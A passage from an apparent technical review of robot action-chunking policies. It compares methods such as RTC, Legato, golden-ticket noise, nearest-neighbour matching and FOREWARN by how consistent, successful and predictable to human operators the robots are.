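Temporal ensembling also needed a new chunk after every action instead of every ten, so it used much more computation in total than the table suggests. Each success rate comes from 1,300 simulated runs, and the differences among independent chunks, RTC and SEAM are small enough that they could be due to chance. On these tasks, holding the policy to its plan made its movement smoother but did not clearly raise its success rate.

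### Training a policy to continue its own plan

RTC and SEAM correct a policy that never learned to continue an earlier chunk. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a robot using RTC can still change strategy. In one illustrated bowl-stacking run, the robot alternated between bowls and between its two arms from one chunk to the next.

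Their method, *Legato*, makes continuation part of the training. Instead of starting each training example from pure noise, Legato starts from a mixture of noise *ε* and the recorded actions *A*:

*ε*_mix = (1 − *ω*)*ε* + *ωA*.

The weight *ω* is 1 for the earliest actions in the chunk and falls gradually to 0 for the later ones. When the robot is running, the unexecuted part of its last chunk replaces the recorded actions. The software mixes this old plan in before every denoising step, because mixing it in only once, at the start, let the new chunk drift away from it during denoising. The training target accounts for this repeated mixing.

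On five real tasks, Legato finished 15 to 23 per cent faster than RTC. Stacking bowls took 43 seconds instead of 53, and a pouring task took 76 instead of 95. Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute the speedup to less hesitation between strategies. The bowl-stacking run is consistent with that, but neither completion times nor smoothness scores measure how many changes of strategy Legato prevented.

They also compared Legato with *training-time RTC*, which keeps the already committed actions fixed during training and teaches the policy to generate only the rest. Their own implementation of it took 82 seconds on the pouring task, between the times for RTC and Legato. Legato differs mainly in that it reduces the old plan's influence gradually instead of ending it at a fixed point.

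REMAC, a method by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, addresses the related problem of action chunks that arrive late. By the time a late chunk arrives, the robot has already executed several actions from the old one, so it never uses the opening of the new chunk. REMAC leaves a random number of opening actions out of the training loss, and the policy learns to continue well even when the robot's first few actions came from another source. At run time, the software also keeps the overlapping actions from the old chunk.

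In the twelve simulated tasks that Black and colleagues designed, a policy trained without REMAC succeeded in 83 per cent of runs with no delay and 45 per cent with the longest delay. With REMAC, it succeeded in 89 and 78 per cent. Adding RTC to the retrained policy raised the success rate at the longest delay by only about one percentage point.

On its real grasping tasks, the same team found that RTC became much worse as they added delay, while Black and colleagues had found no loss. The two tests used different robots, policies and control rates, and each team was comparing its own method with competing ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also saw unsmoothed switching improve with longer delays. They suggest that slower computation makes the robot execute more of each chunk, so it switches between chunks less often.

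### Fixing a goal before the motion

The methods above compare movements, but a robot can also commit to a goal. The *Hierarchical Diffusion Policy* of Wang and colleagues uses three networks. The Guider predicts where the robot should next touch the object, and the Actor generates a chunk of movement towards that contact point. During training, the Critic estimates how well a movement suits the chosen contact point, and the Actor learns to increase that estimate. Without the Critic, an Actor trained only to copy demonstrations might learn to ignore the contact point.

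Across six tasks, the policy outperformed the ordinary Diffusion Policy by an average of 20.8 per cent. Wang and colleagues also claim that the robot's intention becomes apparent well in advance. This would help an operator, especially if a screen showed the contact point, but they infer it from how the system works rather than from a test of what observers can foresee. The operator can also choose the contact point, which removes that part of the uncertainty.

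A robot that predicts a goal first can still switch to another one later. Each time the policy plans, the Guider makes a new prediction by sampling a contact point from a distribution. If the rim and the handle of a mug were equally likely at four successive planning steps, and the draws were independent, the Guider would choose the same one all four times with probability 0.125, as before. To prevent switching, the software could keep the contact point until the robot reaches it or the object moves more than a set distance.

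Fixing the contact point on the handle of the cup still leaves other choices open, such as which side of the bottle the arm goes round, because the Actor samples its movements too. To prevent a change of route, a designer would need a subgoal that distinguishes the routes, such as a point to the left of the bottle that the hand must pass through.

### The price of commitment

A robot held to a plan may react late when the scene changes. In the cup-holding test of Liu, Hamid and colleagues, a full chunk lasted 1.6 seconds. If the cup starts to move just after the camera takes an image, a robot that executes the whole chunk cannot respond for 1.6 seconds. At 5 centimetres a second, the cup will have moved 8 centimetres by then, and it will move further while the robot computes the next chunk.

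Bidirectional Decoding and RTC avoid some of this delay because they compute new chunks from fresh images before the old plan has run out. If RTC starts a new chunk every half second and needs 0.12 seconds to compute it, the robot can begin to respond within about 0.62 seconds. The pull towards the old plan still allows small corrections, such as following a cup that has moved slightly, but it makes changing route harder, which is a problem when the old plan has become wrong.

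In one simulated task described by Zhan and colleagues, RTC could hold the robot to a failed early grasp when it should have tried again. Success on that task was 90.8 per cent with RTC, 91.5 per cent with independent chunks and 99.2 per cent with SEAM, which holds the robot to its plan less strongly. SEAM has the same problem if an engineer increases its strength, which is set by *λ*. Raising *λ* from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced success over all ten tasks from 95.7 to 89.5 per cent and made the boundaries between chunks slightly rougher.

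For an operator, the most worrying case is a person entering the robot's path. If a colleague reaches in on the left after the robot's hand has started that way, going right might be the best response, but a method that favours the old plan makes the robot less likely to do so. The tests with moving cups and targets do not show how much less likely, since the robot could usually keep its strategy and adjust its aim. A robot that works near people therefore needs a way to stop or discard its plan that does not depend on the policy choosing a better chunk.

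The software should also clear the old plan whenever a person has taken control. Suppose the operator moves the robot's hand from the left of the bottle to the right and then returns control. A saved chunk still describes passing on the left, so using it as a reference would pull the robot back towards the motion the operator has just overruled.

### What commitment gives an operator

If a robot reliably finishes the route it begins, the operator can predict the rest of the pass after seeing the first chunk. A robot that chooses independently four times between two equally likely routes produces four bits of surprise in every run, while one that commits after its first choice produces only one bit, at the start, when the hand is still far from the bottle. The operator is also more likely to choose the right correction in a takeover, because the route will not change while they are deciding.

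Holding a robot to one plan during a run does not make it choose the same plan in the next run. A robot that chooses evenly between two routes and never switches partway will still take a different route from last time in half its runs. With a 90/10 split, it will do so in 18 per cent. Making the initial choice more consistent requires a different method, such as using the same noise vector for every run.

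The experiments also did not test whether operators benefit. They measured success, speed and smoothness, but a robot can move smoothly along a route that nobody expected.

Smoothing might even make some changes harder to notice. When a robot jerks from one route towards the other, the operator at least sees that something has changed. If the hand drifts gradually across the front of the bottle, the operator may not realise what is happening until the hand is close to the bottle. Software can still measure how much the old and new chunks disagree before smoothing out the difference, and could use that measurement to alert the operator.

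Researchers could test the main benefit of holding a robot to its plan by pausing videos of robot runs after the first chunk of actions and asking operators which route the hand will take. The videos should include runs with and without a method such as RTC, at similar success rates. If the method helps, operators should predict the rest of a run more accurately when the robot uses it, but their guesses before the robot starts moving should be no more accurate.

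## Reducing the variance of sampling

A robot that finishes every route it begins can still take a different route on the next run, because its first action chunk depends on new random numbers. Engineers can make the policy repeatable by always supplying the same numbers. They can also combine many samples, or train a policy that needs no random numbers.

### Greedy decoding and zero noise

For a policy that outputs tokens, the simplest change is to lower the softmax temperature. In the earlier example, the hand went right in 27 per cent of draws at temperature 1. That share falls to 0.7 per cent at temperature 0.2 and to about one draw in 22,000 at 0.1. Greedy decoding removes the remaining variation.

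The nearest equivalent for a flow or DDIM policy is *zero noise*, in which every chunk starts from a block of zeros, the centre of the bell curve. (A DDPM policy also adds fresh noise at each step, which engineers would have to remove.) In the earlier flow-matching example, the policy gave the right-hand route a probability of 70 per cent, and the dividing line between left and right was at −0.52. Zero is above that line, so the hand goes right. If the left-hand route becomes the likelier one, the line moves above zero and the hand goes left. Zero noise therefore picks the likelier route in this example, as greedy decoding does. If the routes are equally likely, zero falls on the line and the hand ends up in the middle of the bottle.

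A trained policy is unlikely to be so evenly balanced, and in tests by Pan and colleagues, zero noise lowered the success rate by at most two percentage points. But Wang and colleagues, who developed the SteerGenPO method, argue that zero is an arbitrary choice. If a policy outputs a bell curve over actions, training by trial and error moves the curve's centre towards good actions. In a flow policy, training changes the function that turns noise into actions, and nothing ensures that zero noise produces the best action.

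SteerGenPO first trains a flow policy with random noise, which helps the robot discover good behaviour. It then freezes that policy and trains a small second network to choose a noise vector for each state, so the deployed robot makes no random draw. A penalty on long vectors keeps the choice within the range that the frozen policy handles reliably. When Wang and colleagues tested all three kinds of noise on the same frozen policies, random noise did worst, zero noise did well and the learned choice did best. Across six simulated tasks, SteerGenPO earned between 2 and 17 per cent more reward than the first stage alone. The smallest gain was on the only task with a robot arm, and the other five involved walking robots.

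### Golden tickets

Patil and colleagues use one noise vector for every chunk of every run. They call any such vector a *lottery ticket*, and one that beats random noise a *golden ticket*. The policy itself stays unchanged. To find a golden ticket, they look for the vector *w* with the highest average reward,

*J*(*w*) = (1/*M*) Σₘ *R*ₘ(*w*),

where *R*ₘ(*w*) is the reward from a run that begins in starting state *m*.

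The simplest method, random search, draws a set of vectors, tries each from the same *M* starting states and keeps the best. The *cross-entropy method* narrows the search by drawing a batch of vectors from a bell curve, testing them, and moving the centre and width of the curve towards those of the best few before drawing the next batch. It can also save runs by dropping vectors that do poorly from the first few starting states.

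With a fixed number of runs, testing more vectors means testing each from fewer starting states. The best-scoring vector may then have scored well because of the particular states used in the search, so Patil and colleagues measured its success from new starting states.

In a simulated task, the choice of vector changed the route a robot took past three rows of obstacles to a finish line. The demonstrations covered two routes, but with random noise the trained policy also used others. When Patil and colleagues ran the policy with 300 different constant vectors, it took a wide range of routes. Only a few vectors led to one of the demonstrated routes, and even fewer led to a particular route that was absent from the demonstrations.

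An engineer could use this variety to choose a route that suits the operator, for instance by rewarding only passes on the left. The engineer can also rescore the recorded runs for a new goal without moving the robot. But with constant noise, a robot can act in ways its teachers did not. An operator who knows only the demonstrations could be surprised by the first run, though probably not by the tenth.

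Golden tickets beat random noise on 46 of 51 tasks and matched it on three more. The largest gain was on a simulated task of putting an aubergine in a sink, where success rose from 21 to 100 per cent. Results varied between searches, and three separate searches on the same task found tickets that succeeded 68, 64 and 76 per cent of the time. On a precise insertion task called Square, the best ticket did worse than random noise, scoring 42.6 per cent against 52.2 per cent.

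Some of the simulated searches were enormous, with 5,000 vectors and 100 starting states for each. The searches on a real robot arm took less than an hour:

| Task | Random noise | Golden ticket | Test runs | Search runs | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | 80% | 98% | 50 | 150 | 30 min |
| Assemble a piston | 60% | 88% | 25 | 61 | 45 min |
| Pick up a banana | 50% | 68% | 50 | 50 | 11 min |
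| Push a cup | 40% | 100% | 10 | 50 | 10 min |

The ticket that pushed the cup successfully in all ten runs may still fail sometimes, because a ticket with a true success rate of 80 per cent would get the same score in about one test in nine. The block search also found a ticket that succeeded in only 2 of 50 runs, so an operator could reliably predict that the robot would fail with it.

Tickets do not transfer reliably between tasks. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks, one ticket succeeded every time on its own task but never on four others, where random noise succeeded in 52 to 86 per cent of runs. The best all-round ticket averaged 79.0 per cent, slightly below the 81.6 per cent for random noise. Searching for a ticket on related tasks together worked better, and one found this way raised average success at opening and closing a drawer from 74.5 to 97.8 per cent.

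Even on a single task, a constant vector can give different routes. In the flow-matching example, a constant noise value of 0.5 sends the hand right until the policy gives the left-hand route a probability above 69 per cent, while a value of 2 does so until that probability exceeds 98 per cent. An engineer who wants a steady route should therefore choose a vector far from the dividing line. A search that considers only success may not find one, because a hand that goes left on some runs and right on others can succeed every time. Patil and colleagues scored success and speed, but not how consistently the robot took the same route.

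### Averages and typical samples

Software can average many samples drawn for one observation instead of fixing the noise. If the samples form a single cluster, this removes most of the random variation. Averaging 64 independent samples makes the spread eight times smaller, so a path that varied by 8 millimetres would vary by 1 millimetre. Pan and colleagues found that averaging reduced success only slightly on their manipulation tasks, where the samples formed single clusters.

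Rodríguez-Vidal, Porres and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a diffusion policy to set the throttle, steering and brake of a simulated car. The policy draws ten candidate actions for each decision. When the candidates split between accelerating and braking, both their mean and their median came out close to coasting. For a car approaching an amber light, braking and accelerating may both be safe, but coasting could leave it in the junction when the light turns red.

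Their remedy, *nearest-neighbour matching*, selects the candidate that is closest on average to the others. For *K* candidates *u*, the score of candidate *k* is

*s*ₖ = (1/(*K* − 1)) Σ_{ℓ≠*k*} *d*(*u*ₖ, *u*_ℓ),

where *d* is the average difference in throttle, steering and brake. The car executes the candidate with the lowest score, which statisticians call the *medoid*.

In the example of the hand and the bottle, five samples might fall at −10, −9, 9, 10 and 11 centimetres. Their mean is 2.2 centimetres, where the hand would hit the bottle. The sample at 9 has the lowest score, an average distance of 10 centimetres from the others, so the method selects it and the hand passes on the right. The method always selects an action that the policy proposed.

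Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues compared the options on a small set of development routes, using a driving score that counts both progress and infractions:

| Way of choosing the action | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Deterministic regression policy | 74.99 |
| Diffusion policy, single sample | 75.23 |
| Diffusion policy, mean of ten samples | 78.32 |
| Diffusion policy, nearest-neighbour matching | 82.88 |

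The mean did better than a single sample, probably because most sets of candidates did not split into distinct groups and averaging removed some noise. On a larger test of 220 routes, nearest-neighbour matching raised the score from 70.14 for a single sample to 77.90.

The method makes a preferred route more dependable but does not make the policy repeatable, since the ten samples are still random. When the samples form two tight clusters, it picks the larger one. If each sample has a 30 per cent chance of going right, the method chooses the right-hand route about 10 per cent of the time, assuming that ties are broken evenly. If the chance is 10 per cent, it chooses that route about once in 1,100 decisions. If both routes are equally likely in each sample, the method still chooses each one half the time. An operator would see fewer unexpected routes, but might have watched the robot for months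 before seeing the first one.

### A deterministic policy in two steps

Engineers can also avoid the random draw by design. Plain regression does this, but it was less successful than flow on tasks that require precision. Pan and colleagues designed the *minimal iterative policy* (MIP) to find out which part of a flow policy accounts for the difference. It computes an action twice:

*a*₀ = *π*(*o*, 0, 0), then *a* = *π*(*o*, 0.9*a*₀, 0.9).

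The last input indicates which step the network is performing. The first step is ordinary regression from the observation *o*. For the second, the network learns to recover the recorded action from a copy scaled to 90 per cent and mixed with a little random noise. The deployed robot adds no noise, so the same observation always leads to the same action.

With 70 per cent of demonstrations passing on the right, the first step gives the usual compromise of +4 centimetres. The second step receives 3.6, but it was trained only on values close to +9 or −9. Because 3.6 is nearer to +9, an ideal network would correct the action to +10, though a real network might not, having had no training on inputs like 3.6. If the demonstrations were split equally between left and right, even an ideal network would leave the hand at 0.

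On four groups of simulated LIBERO tasks, MIP succeeded in 92.7 per cent of runs on average, flow in 92.5 and regression in 90.6. MIP used two network evaluations per chunk, while flow used about ten. Pan and colleagues also tested a one-step version with noise in training and a two-step version without it. Neither matched flow, so they attribute flow policies' success to combining noise in training with repeated correction. If they are right, a robot can get most of the practical benefit of a generative policy without acting at random.

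### Why repeatable is not yet predictable

Greedy decoding, constant noise and MIP all give the same action for the same input, but a real robot almost never receives exactly the same input twice. Suppose someone knocks the camera slightly, and the logits for left and right change from 2.0 and 1.0 to 1.4 and 1.5. Greedy decoding now sends the hand right on every run. The operator has only ever seen it go left and can see no reason for the change, because the cup and bottle look the same as before.

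At temperature 1, the share of left-hand passes would have fallen less sharply, from 73 to 48 per cent. At temperature 0.1, it would have fallen from almost 100 to 27 per cent. Lowering the temperature removes variation between runs of the same scene, but it makes the policy respond more abruptly to small differences between scenes. It also means that operators don't see the right-hand route until the day the robot takes it, whereas at temperature 1 they would have seen it in about a quarter of runs.

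If the knocked camera stays where it is, the operator can learn the new route within a few runs. But changing light or small differences in where people put the cup could keep switching which route has the higher logit, and a repeatable policy would then look random. Software could reduce this by keeping the usual route unless the other route's logit is higher by a clear margin, such as 0.5. In the example, the logit for right is only 0.1 higher, so the hand would still go left.

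Trained policies can be sensitive in this way. Pan and colleagues started from 100 recorded states, nudged the robot to reach nearby ones, and divided the change in the policy's action by the change in its observation. Regression policies were more sensitive than flow policies in all five comparisons. In Push-T with camera images, the average was 0.55 for regression and 0.20 for flow. These averages don't show how often a small change reverses a route. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) notes that modest changes in camera viewpoint can sharply reduce the success of large vision-language-action policies, but this finding also concerns success rather than routes.

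### The case for keeping alternatives

A robot that always takes the same route fails whenever something blocks that route. If someone leaves a box to the left of the bottle, and none of the demonstrations included a box, the network may not react to it. A policy that always goes left then hits the box on every attempt, and the operator has to take over every time. A policy that goes right in 30 per cent of draws takes 3.3 attempts on average to find the open route, even without reacting to the box.

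The same applies to problems nobody thought to test, such as a grasp that slips on a new kind of cup. In a fleet, all the robots with the same policy and golden ticket could fail on that cup on the same day. With random noise, some of them would probably succeed.

In *Remember What Changes the Odds*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound on a deterministic policy's probability of success when failed attempts leave its input unchanged. Their robot must complete *N* subtasks in order. Each has two possible strategies, only one of which works, and before trying, the policy can guess the right one with probability at most *ρ*. After a wrong guess, a deterministic policy receives the same input and repeats the same guess forever. It can therefore finish the task only if every first guess is right, which happens with probability at most *ρ*ᴺ.

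With *ρ* = 0.7 and ten subtasks, that is 2.8 per cent. A policy that samples the two strategies in a ratio of 70 to 30, with three attempts at each subtask, would finish in about 27 per cent of runs, so random choice helps it recover from failed attempts. Memory helps more, because a policy that remembers its failures and tries the other strategy next would always finish, apart from slips. In a simulated ten-subtask version, Liu and colleagues' memory system succeeded in 88.0 per cent of runs, but in 1.7 per cent when they removed its records of failures.

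### What happens on a second attempt

Experiments with retries suggest that a policy's success depends partly on the random draw. *TapSampling* (2026) reports that sampled policies succeed in some trials and fail in others under identical conditions. When a simulated robot got one retry, it completed 39.5 per cent of the subtasks it had failed. The simulator restored the scene before each retry, so the new random numbers probably explain the different outcomes. A deterministic policy would have failed again in a simulator that repeats exactly.

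A real robot has to retry in the scene that its failure left behind. *FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by returning the arm to its starting pose but leaving the objects where they were. Allowing up to five attempts raised the average success rate of an ordinary diffusion policy from 47.0 to 59.1 per cent on one group of six tasks, and from 52.2 to 64.9 per cent on another set of benchmarks.

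These gains are much smaller than independent attempts would have produced. If every attempt on the first six tasks had been independent and as likely to succeed as the first, about 95 per cent of runs would have succeeded within five attempts. Some starting positions were probably harder than others, and a failed attempt may have knocked the object somewhere worse. Hao and colleagues also observe that a policy often repeats its mistake when it runs again. Sampling new noise doesn't help much if nearly all samples lead to the same bad grasp.

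Landeg and Tambe tested a different kind of retry. When their software, Backtrack, predicts from the policy's internal signals that a run is about to fail, it moves the arm back along its recent path and lets the unchanged policy try again. On long simulated tasks, Backtrack prevented 19 to 48 per cent of the failures of three vision-language-action policies. The second attempt could differ from the first because of new random numbers, a slightly different arm position or a changed scene, and Landeg and Tambe did not separate these causes.

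No published experiment appears to have compared deterministic and sampled execution of the same policy after the same failure. The test would need only one trained flow policy, run repeatedly from each failed scene with zero noise and with random noise. Until someone runs it, the value of random retries on real robots remains uncertain.

### Keeping alternatives in reserve

A robot can keep alternatives available without choosing among them at random on every run. An engineer could find one golden ticket that makes the robot pass the bottle on the left and another that makes it pass on the right. The robot would use the left-hand ticket by default, and the right-hand one when the left is blocked or an attempt there has failed. Patil and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for choosing between fast and reliable tickets. An operator could learn the rule "left unless something is in the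 way", and could usually see why the robot switched sides.

Several methods vary the robot's actions only when variety is useful. After a failure, the robot in *CCDP* (2025) switches to another variation from its demonstrations, which may be an uncommon one, instead of sampling the same actions again. *FoRe* (2026), a method for recovering from failed grasps, adds random variation to a deterministic policy during training so that the policy can learn which retries work. SteerGenPO likewise explores randomly during training and acts deterministically afterwards.

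After each failure, FAR, the method of Hao and colleagues, finds the chunks after which the estimated chance of success fell, samples alternatives, and briefly retrains the policy to prefer them. It also adds small random disturbances to the retry. FAR raised average success on the two sets of tasks to 63.4 and 70.9 per cent, 4 to 6 points more than plain retries. An earlier method that only steered sampling away from recent failures did no better than plain retries on average. Retraining has a drawback for the operator, because the next attempt comes from a slightly different policy than the one they have been watching.

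A golden ticket can bring out only behaviour that the trained policy can already produce, so software cannot call on a reserve strategy that the policy lacks. Most of the standard Push-T policies that Zhang and colleagues trained had almost lost their second direction. Training methods that preserve several strategies, such as noise matching, therefore remain useful even for a robot that will normally show the operator only one.

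The software also has to recognise when to switch. Landeg and Tambe tested their failure detector on 2,772 recorded runs of π0.5, of which 135 failed. At a strict setting, it flagged about 108 of the failures (80 per cent) and about 53 of the successes (2 per cent). If each alarm triggered a change of route, about a third of the changes would interrupt a run that was going well, and the operator would see no reason for the change. A more sensitive setting caught 96 per cent of the failures, but more than half of its alarms were false.

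## Showing the operator candidate actions

Even when engineers limit a robot's randomness, an operator who has not yet learned its usual behavior must guess which route the arm will take. Software can remove the need to guess by computing the next action chunk and displaying it before the arm moves. It can also sample many chunks for the same image, display the different strategies among them and let someone choose one.

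A system that offers a choice draws a batch of chunks from the policy and groups them into strategies. It displays one motion from each group with the group's share of the batch. A person or a program picks one, and the robot executes it. In the cup and bottle example, the screen might show a line around the left marked "90 of 100 samples" and a line around the right marked "10 of 100".

### Grouping samples into strategies

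In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) describe FOREWARN, a system that samples 100 plans and reduces them to six candidates. They tested it on a robot arm that picked up a cup, picked up a bag of chips, or moved a fork into a bowl. For each task, they trained a diffusion policy on 100 demonstrations that deliberately mixed strategies. For example, the arm grasped the cup by the handle in half the cup demonstrations and by the rim in the other half.

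To group plans, the software must measure how much two motions differ. Comparing them moment by moment exaggerates the difference between a slow and a fast pass along the same route. Suppose the hand's sideways position at four successive moments is 0, 0, −5 and −10 centimetres in a slow pass on the left, and 0, −5, −10 and −10 in a faster one. The differences add up to 10 centimetres, although the hand visits the same places in the same order.

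*Dynamic time warping* lets one moment on a path match several moments on the other, as long as the order stays the same. It fills in a table of costs,

*D*(*i*, *j*) = *d*(*i*, *j*) + min[*D*(*i*−1, *j*), *D*(*i*, *j*−1), *D*(*i*−1, *j*−1)],

where *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between position *i* on one path and position *j* on the other. The last entry in the table is the difference between the paths. For the two passes on the left it is 0. A pass on the right, at 0, 5, 10 and 10 centimetres, differs from the slow left-hand pass by 40 centimetres with or without warping.

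The software then groups the plans using *k-means* clustering. It starts with six centre paths, assigns each plan to the nearest one, replaces each centre with the average of its plans, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The six final averages become the candidates. Wu and colleagues describe this procedure in their paper's appendix, but in the main text they instead name non-maximum suppression, which keeps one plan and discards its near-duplicates.

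With too few groups, k-means combines different strategies, and the average of a left-hand and a right-hand pass again steers the hand into the bottle. Displaying and executing an actual sample from the middle of each group would avoid that. With too many groups, the operator sees several versions of one strategy and may take them for real alternatives. *REALM* also groups samples with k-means, and estimates how much uncertainty would remain after a person chose a group by averaging the uncertainty inside the groups, weighted by each group's share of the samples. If much uncertainty remains, the samples probably do not form that number of distinct strategies.

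A display can only show strategies that appear in the batch. A strategy that the policy uses 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of appearing among 100 samples, but only a 5 per cent chance among five. If training has collapsed the policy into a single strategy, as happened to most of the Push-T policies described earlier, all six candidates will be versions of that strategy.

The share on the screen estimates how often the policy would choose a strategy when left alone. An operator could easily misread it as the chance of success. A policy can sample a poor grasp most of the time and a good one only rarely, and Wu and colleagues designed FOREWARN for this situation.

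### A program that chooses

FOREWARN chooses an action with a *vision-language model*, a large network that takes in images and text and outputs text. Such models are poor at judging a list of arm positions, so Wu and colleagues first pass each candidate to a *world model*, a network that predicts what would happen if the robot carried it out. The vision-language model describes each prediction in a sentence, such as that the robot grasps the cup by the handle. It then uses the six descriptions and the instruction to pick a candidate.

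The instruction for the cup was to serve water to a guest, which called for grasping the handle. Wu and colleagues later changed it to say that oil covered the handle, so the robot should grasp the rim instead. They changed the other two instructions in similar ways, without retraining anything. A run counted as a success only if the robot completed the task in the way the instruction called for.

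| Task | Original instruction, policy alone | Original instruction, FOREWARN | New instruction, policy alone | New instruction, FOREWARN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 30% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Bag | 20% | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Fork | 10% | 70% | 30% | 60% |

Wu and colleagues report 20 runs for each figure, but their error margins match what ten runs would give. The gains under the original instructions are large enough to be convincing with either number of runs, but some of the gains under the new instructions could be partly luck. A simpler program, trained to label predicted outcomes as success or failure, did as well as FOREWARN under the original instructions. Under the new ones it succeeded in 0, 10 and 20 per cent of runs, because it had learned which grasps were right for the original instructions.

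Choosing took 3.7 seconds, of which the world model accounted for only 0.1. Programs can choose much faster if they do less at each step. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026), a vision-language model produces one reference path at the start of a run. A geometric check then compares five sampled chunks with that path in under a millisecond, so the robot can choose 15 times a second.

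If a program chooses among the candidate actions by a rule that the operator knows, such as "never touch the rim", the robot is easier to predict than one that samples freely. But the operator still does not see the choice before the robot acts on it, and the program can misjudge a candidate.

### What changes when a person chooses

If the robot does what the screen showed, an operator who picks the left route knows which way the hand will go, so the surprise about the route falls to zero bits. The operator may also know things that the cameras miss, such as that a colleague is about to reach for a tray on the right.

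However, an operator would need about 26 seconds to watch all six candidates one after another, because FOREWARN's world model predicts 64 steps, or about 4.3 seconds of motion, for each. Lines drawn over the camera image would be quicker to review, but they do not easily show a grip that is about to slip. Written captions, which FOREWARN already produces, might help. In its tests, 87 per cent of the captions for the cup and 75 per cent of those for the bag were right. If errors were independent, an operator choosing among six bag candidates would see six correct captions only 18 per cent of the time.

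Designers can also show fewer options. *Improving through Interaction* (2026), a study in which people ranked robot handovers and gestures, presented three trajectories at a time to limit the load on working memory. In its pilot, people had needed a way to refer back to trajectories they had already seen. *REALM* similarly assigns a lower value to a choice among three options than to a choice among two when both would leave the same uncertainty.

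An operator must also be able to reject every option. Wu and colleagues assume that the policy can already produce a suitable plan, and leave to future work the problem of detecting when no candidate is suitable. A person can often see this at a glance, but without a "none of these" button, they would have to approve a bad motion or stop the robot.

### Asking for a route that the samples lack

Instead of choosing from a menu, the operator can tell the policy what they want. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, let people click on a point, sketch a path or push the robot's hand. The software translates each input into a cost. For a sketch *z*, the cost of a path *s* is

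*ξ* = Σₜ ‖*s*ₜ − *z*ₜ‖²,

the summed squared distance between matching positions. A push simply fixes the first part of the path, and the policy generates the rest.

The software can use this cost to rank finished samples and select the one closest to the sketch. It can also guide the diffusion process by adding the gradient of the cost to the network's noise estimate at every step, which moves the chunk towards the sketch. Ranking keeps the robot within what the policy has learned, but it can only choose among the routes already sampled. Guidance can produce other routes, but these may require motions that the policy never learned to carry out.

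Wang, Wang and colleagues measured this trade-off on a simulated task of stacking four blocks in the user's preferred order. The user watched the policy's unguided samples in virtual reality, then sketched a path to the block they wanted next.

| Way of using the sketch | Robot went for the intended block | Pick or placement succeeded | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the closest sample | 33% | 100% | 33% |
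| Guide the early steps only | 83% | 84% | 67% |
| Guide every step | 86% | 15% | 15% |

Selecting among samples never disrupted the robot's movements, but the robot went for the wrong block two-thirds of the time. With guidance at every step, it usually headed for the right block but then failed to grasp or place it. Guiding only the early steps worked best, because those steps determine the general direction of the motion and the policy can then finish it as usual.

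Another method, *stochastic sampling*, repeats the guided step several times at each noise level. Ordinary guidance roughly adds the policy's distribution to the user's preference, so some samples may fit the sketch but be unlikely under the policy. Repeating the step comes closer to multiplying the two, which leaves little probability on paths that are unlikely under the policy. If an operator carelessly sketches a line that clips the right side of the bottle, the robot should still pass normally on the right.

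In a simulated maze, many of the sketches crossed walls. Ordinary guidance cut the average distance between the generated paths and the sketch from 0.28 to 0.18 but raised collisions from 1 to 6 per cent. Stochastic sampling reduced the distance to 0.12 and kept collisions at 1 per cent. Ranking did not help another kind of policy whose samples were nearly alike.

*RoboPrompt* argues that this kind of steering still depends on the policy's own distribution, which may not contain the movement needed to recover from a failure. It instead turns the person's input into a draft action, which the policy refines. An adjustable starting point for the refinement controls how much of the draft is kept.

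The same trade-off appears in policies that output tokens. Chan and Kao used the token replacement described earlier to let people steer with six keys, one for each direction. As the number of replaced tokens rose from one to six, the robot's path became less direct, and the straight-line distance to the block fell from 72 to 56 per cent of the distance the hand travelled. In a study with seven users, steering raised success over the robot working alone from 10 to 72.5 per cent at putting a banana in a drawer and closing the drawer, and from 16.7 to 93.8 per cent at swapping objects. These results do not show whether steering beats ordinary teleoperation.

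An operator who steers the policy by pressing "left" expects the hand to go left, but the movement may surprise a colleague beside the arm who doesn't know that anyone pressed a key. The operator can be surprised too, if the policy outweighs a weak input. In a toy kitchen, Wang, Wang and colleagues used a red sphere to mark the point the user had clicked, and the sphere turned green when steering became active. The sphere shows that the software has received the request, but not the path the robot will take.

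### Policies that produce scored candidates

Drawing 100 samples and grouping them takes time, which some policies avoid by producing a short list directly. In *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network that outputs five action chunks at once, each with a score predicting the squared error between that chunk and what a demonstrator would have done. The robot executes the chunk with the lowest score.

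Each demonstration trains only the candidate closest to it. If one candidate happens to start slightly to the left of the bottle and another slightly to the right, demonstrations on the left train the first and demonstrations on the right train the second. The candidates therefore move apart instead of settling on the average. The network does not sample randomly, so the same input always gives the same list of candidates.

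Qi and colleagues had a humanoid robot pick up a plate, pass it from one hand to the other and put it in a dishwasher rack. Their policy completed the insertion in seven of ten trials, against five for a diffusion policy and five for plain regression, a difference that could easily be luck. Comparing ways of using the five candidates gave clearer results:

| Way of using the candidates | Pickup | Handover | Insertion |
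|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted error | 10/10 | 9/10 | 7/10 |
| Random candidate | 10/10 | 6/10 | 3/10 |
| Average of all five | 9/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| Best single candidate throughout | 10/10 | 5/10 | 0/10 |

Qi and colleagues did not show these lists to anyone. The lists look ready to display, but one obstacle is that the candidates specialise in stages of the task rather than in strategies. One candidate was usually selected for reaching and the handover, and another for grasping, so at any given moment several of the five may be motions that no one would want to choose.

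The other obstacle is the score, which measures neither how common a candidate is nor how likely it is to succeed. If 70 per cent of demonstrations pass on the right at +10 centimetres and the rest on the left at −10, the average squared error is 120 for a right-hand candidate and 280 for a left-hand one, so the more common route scores better. But a leftover candidate at +4 would have an error of only 84, so it would look best on the screen even though it would make the hand hit the bottle. The good results for the lowest predicted error suggest that this seldom happened with the dishwasher.

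### Previews of one intended motion

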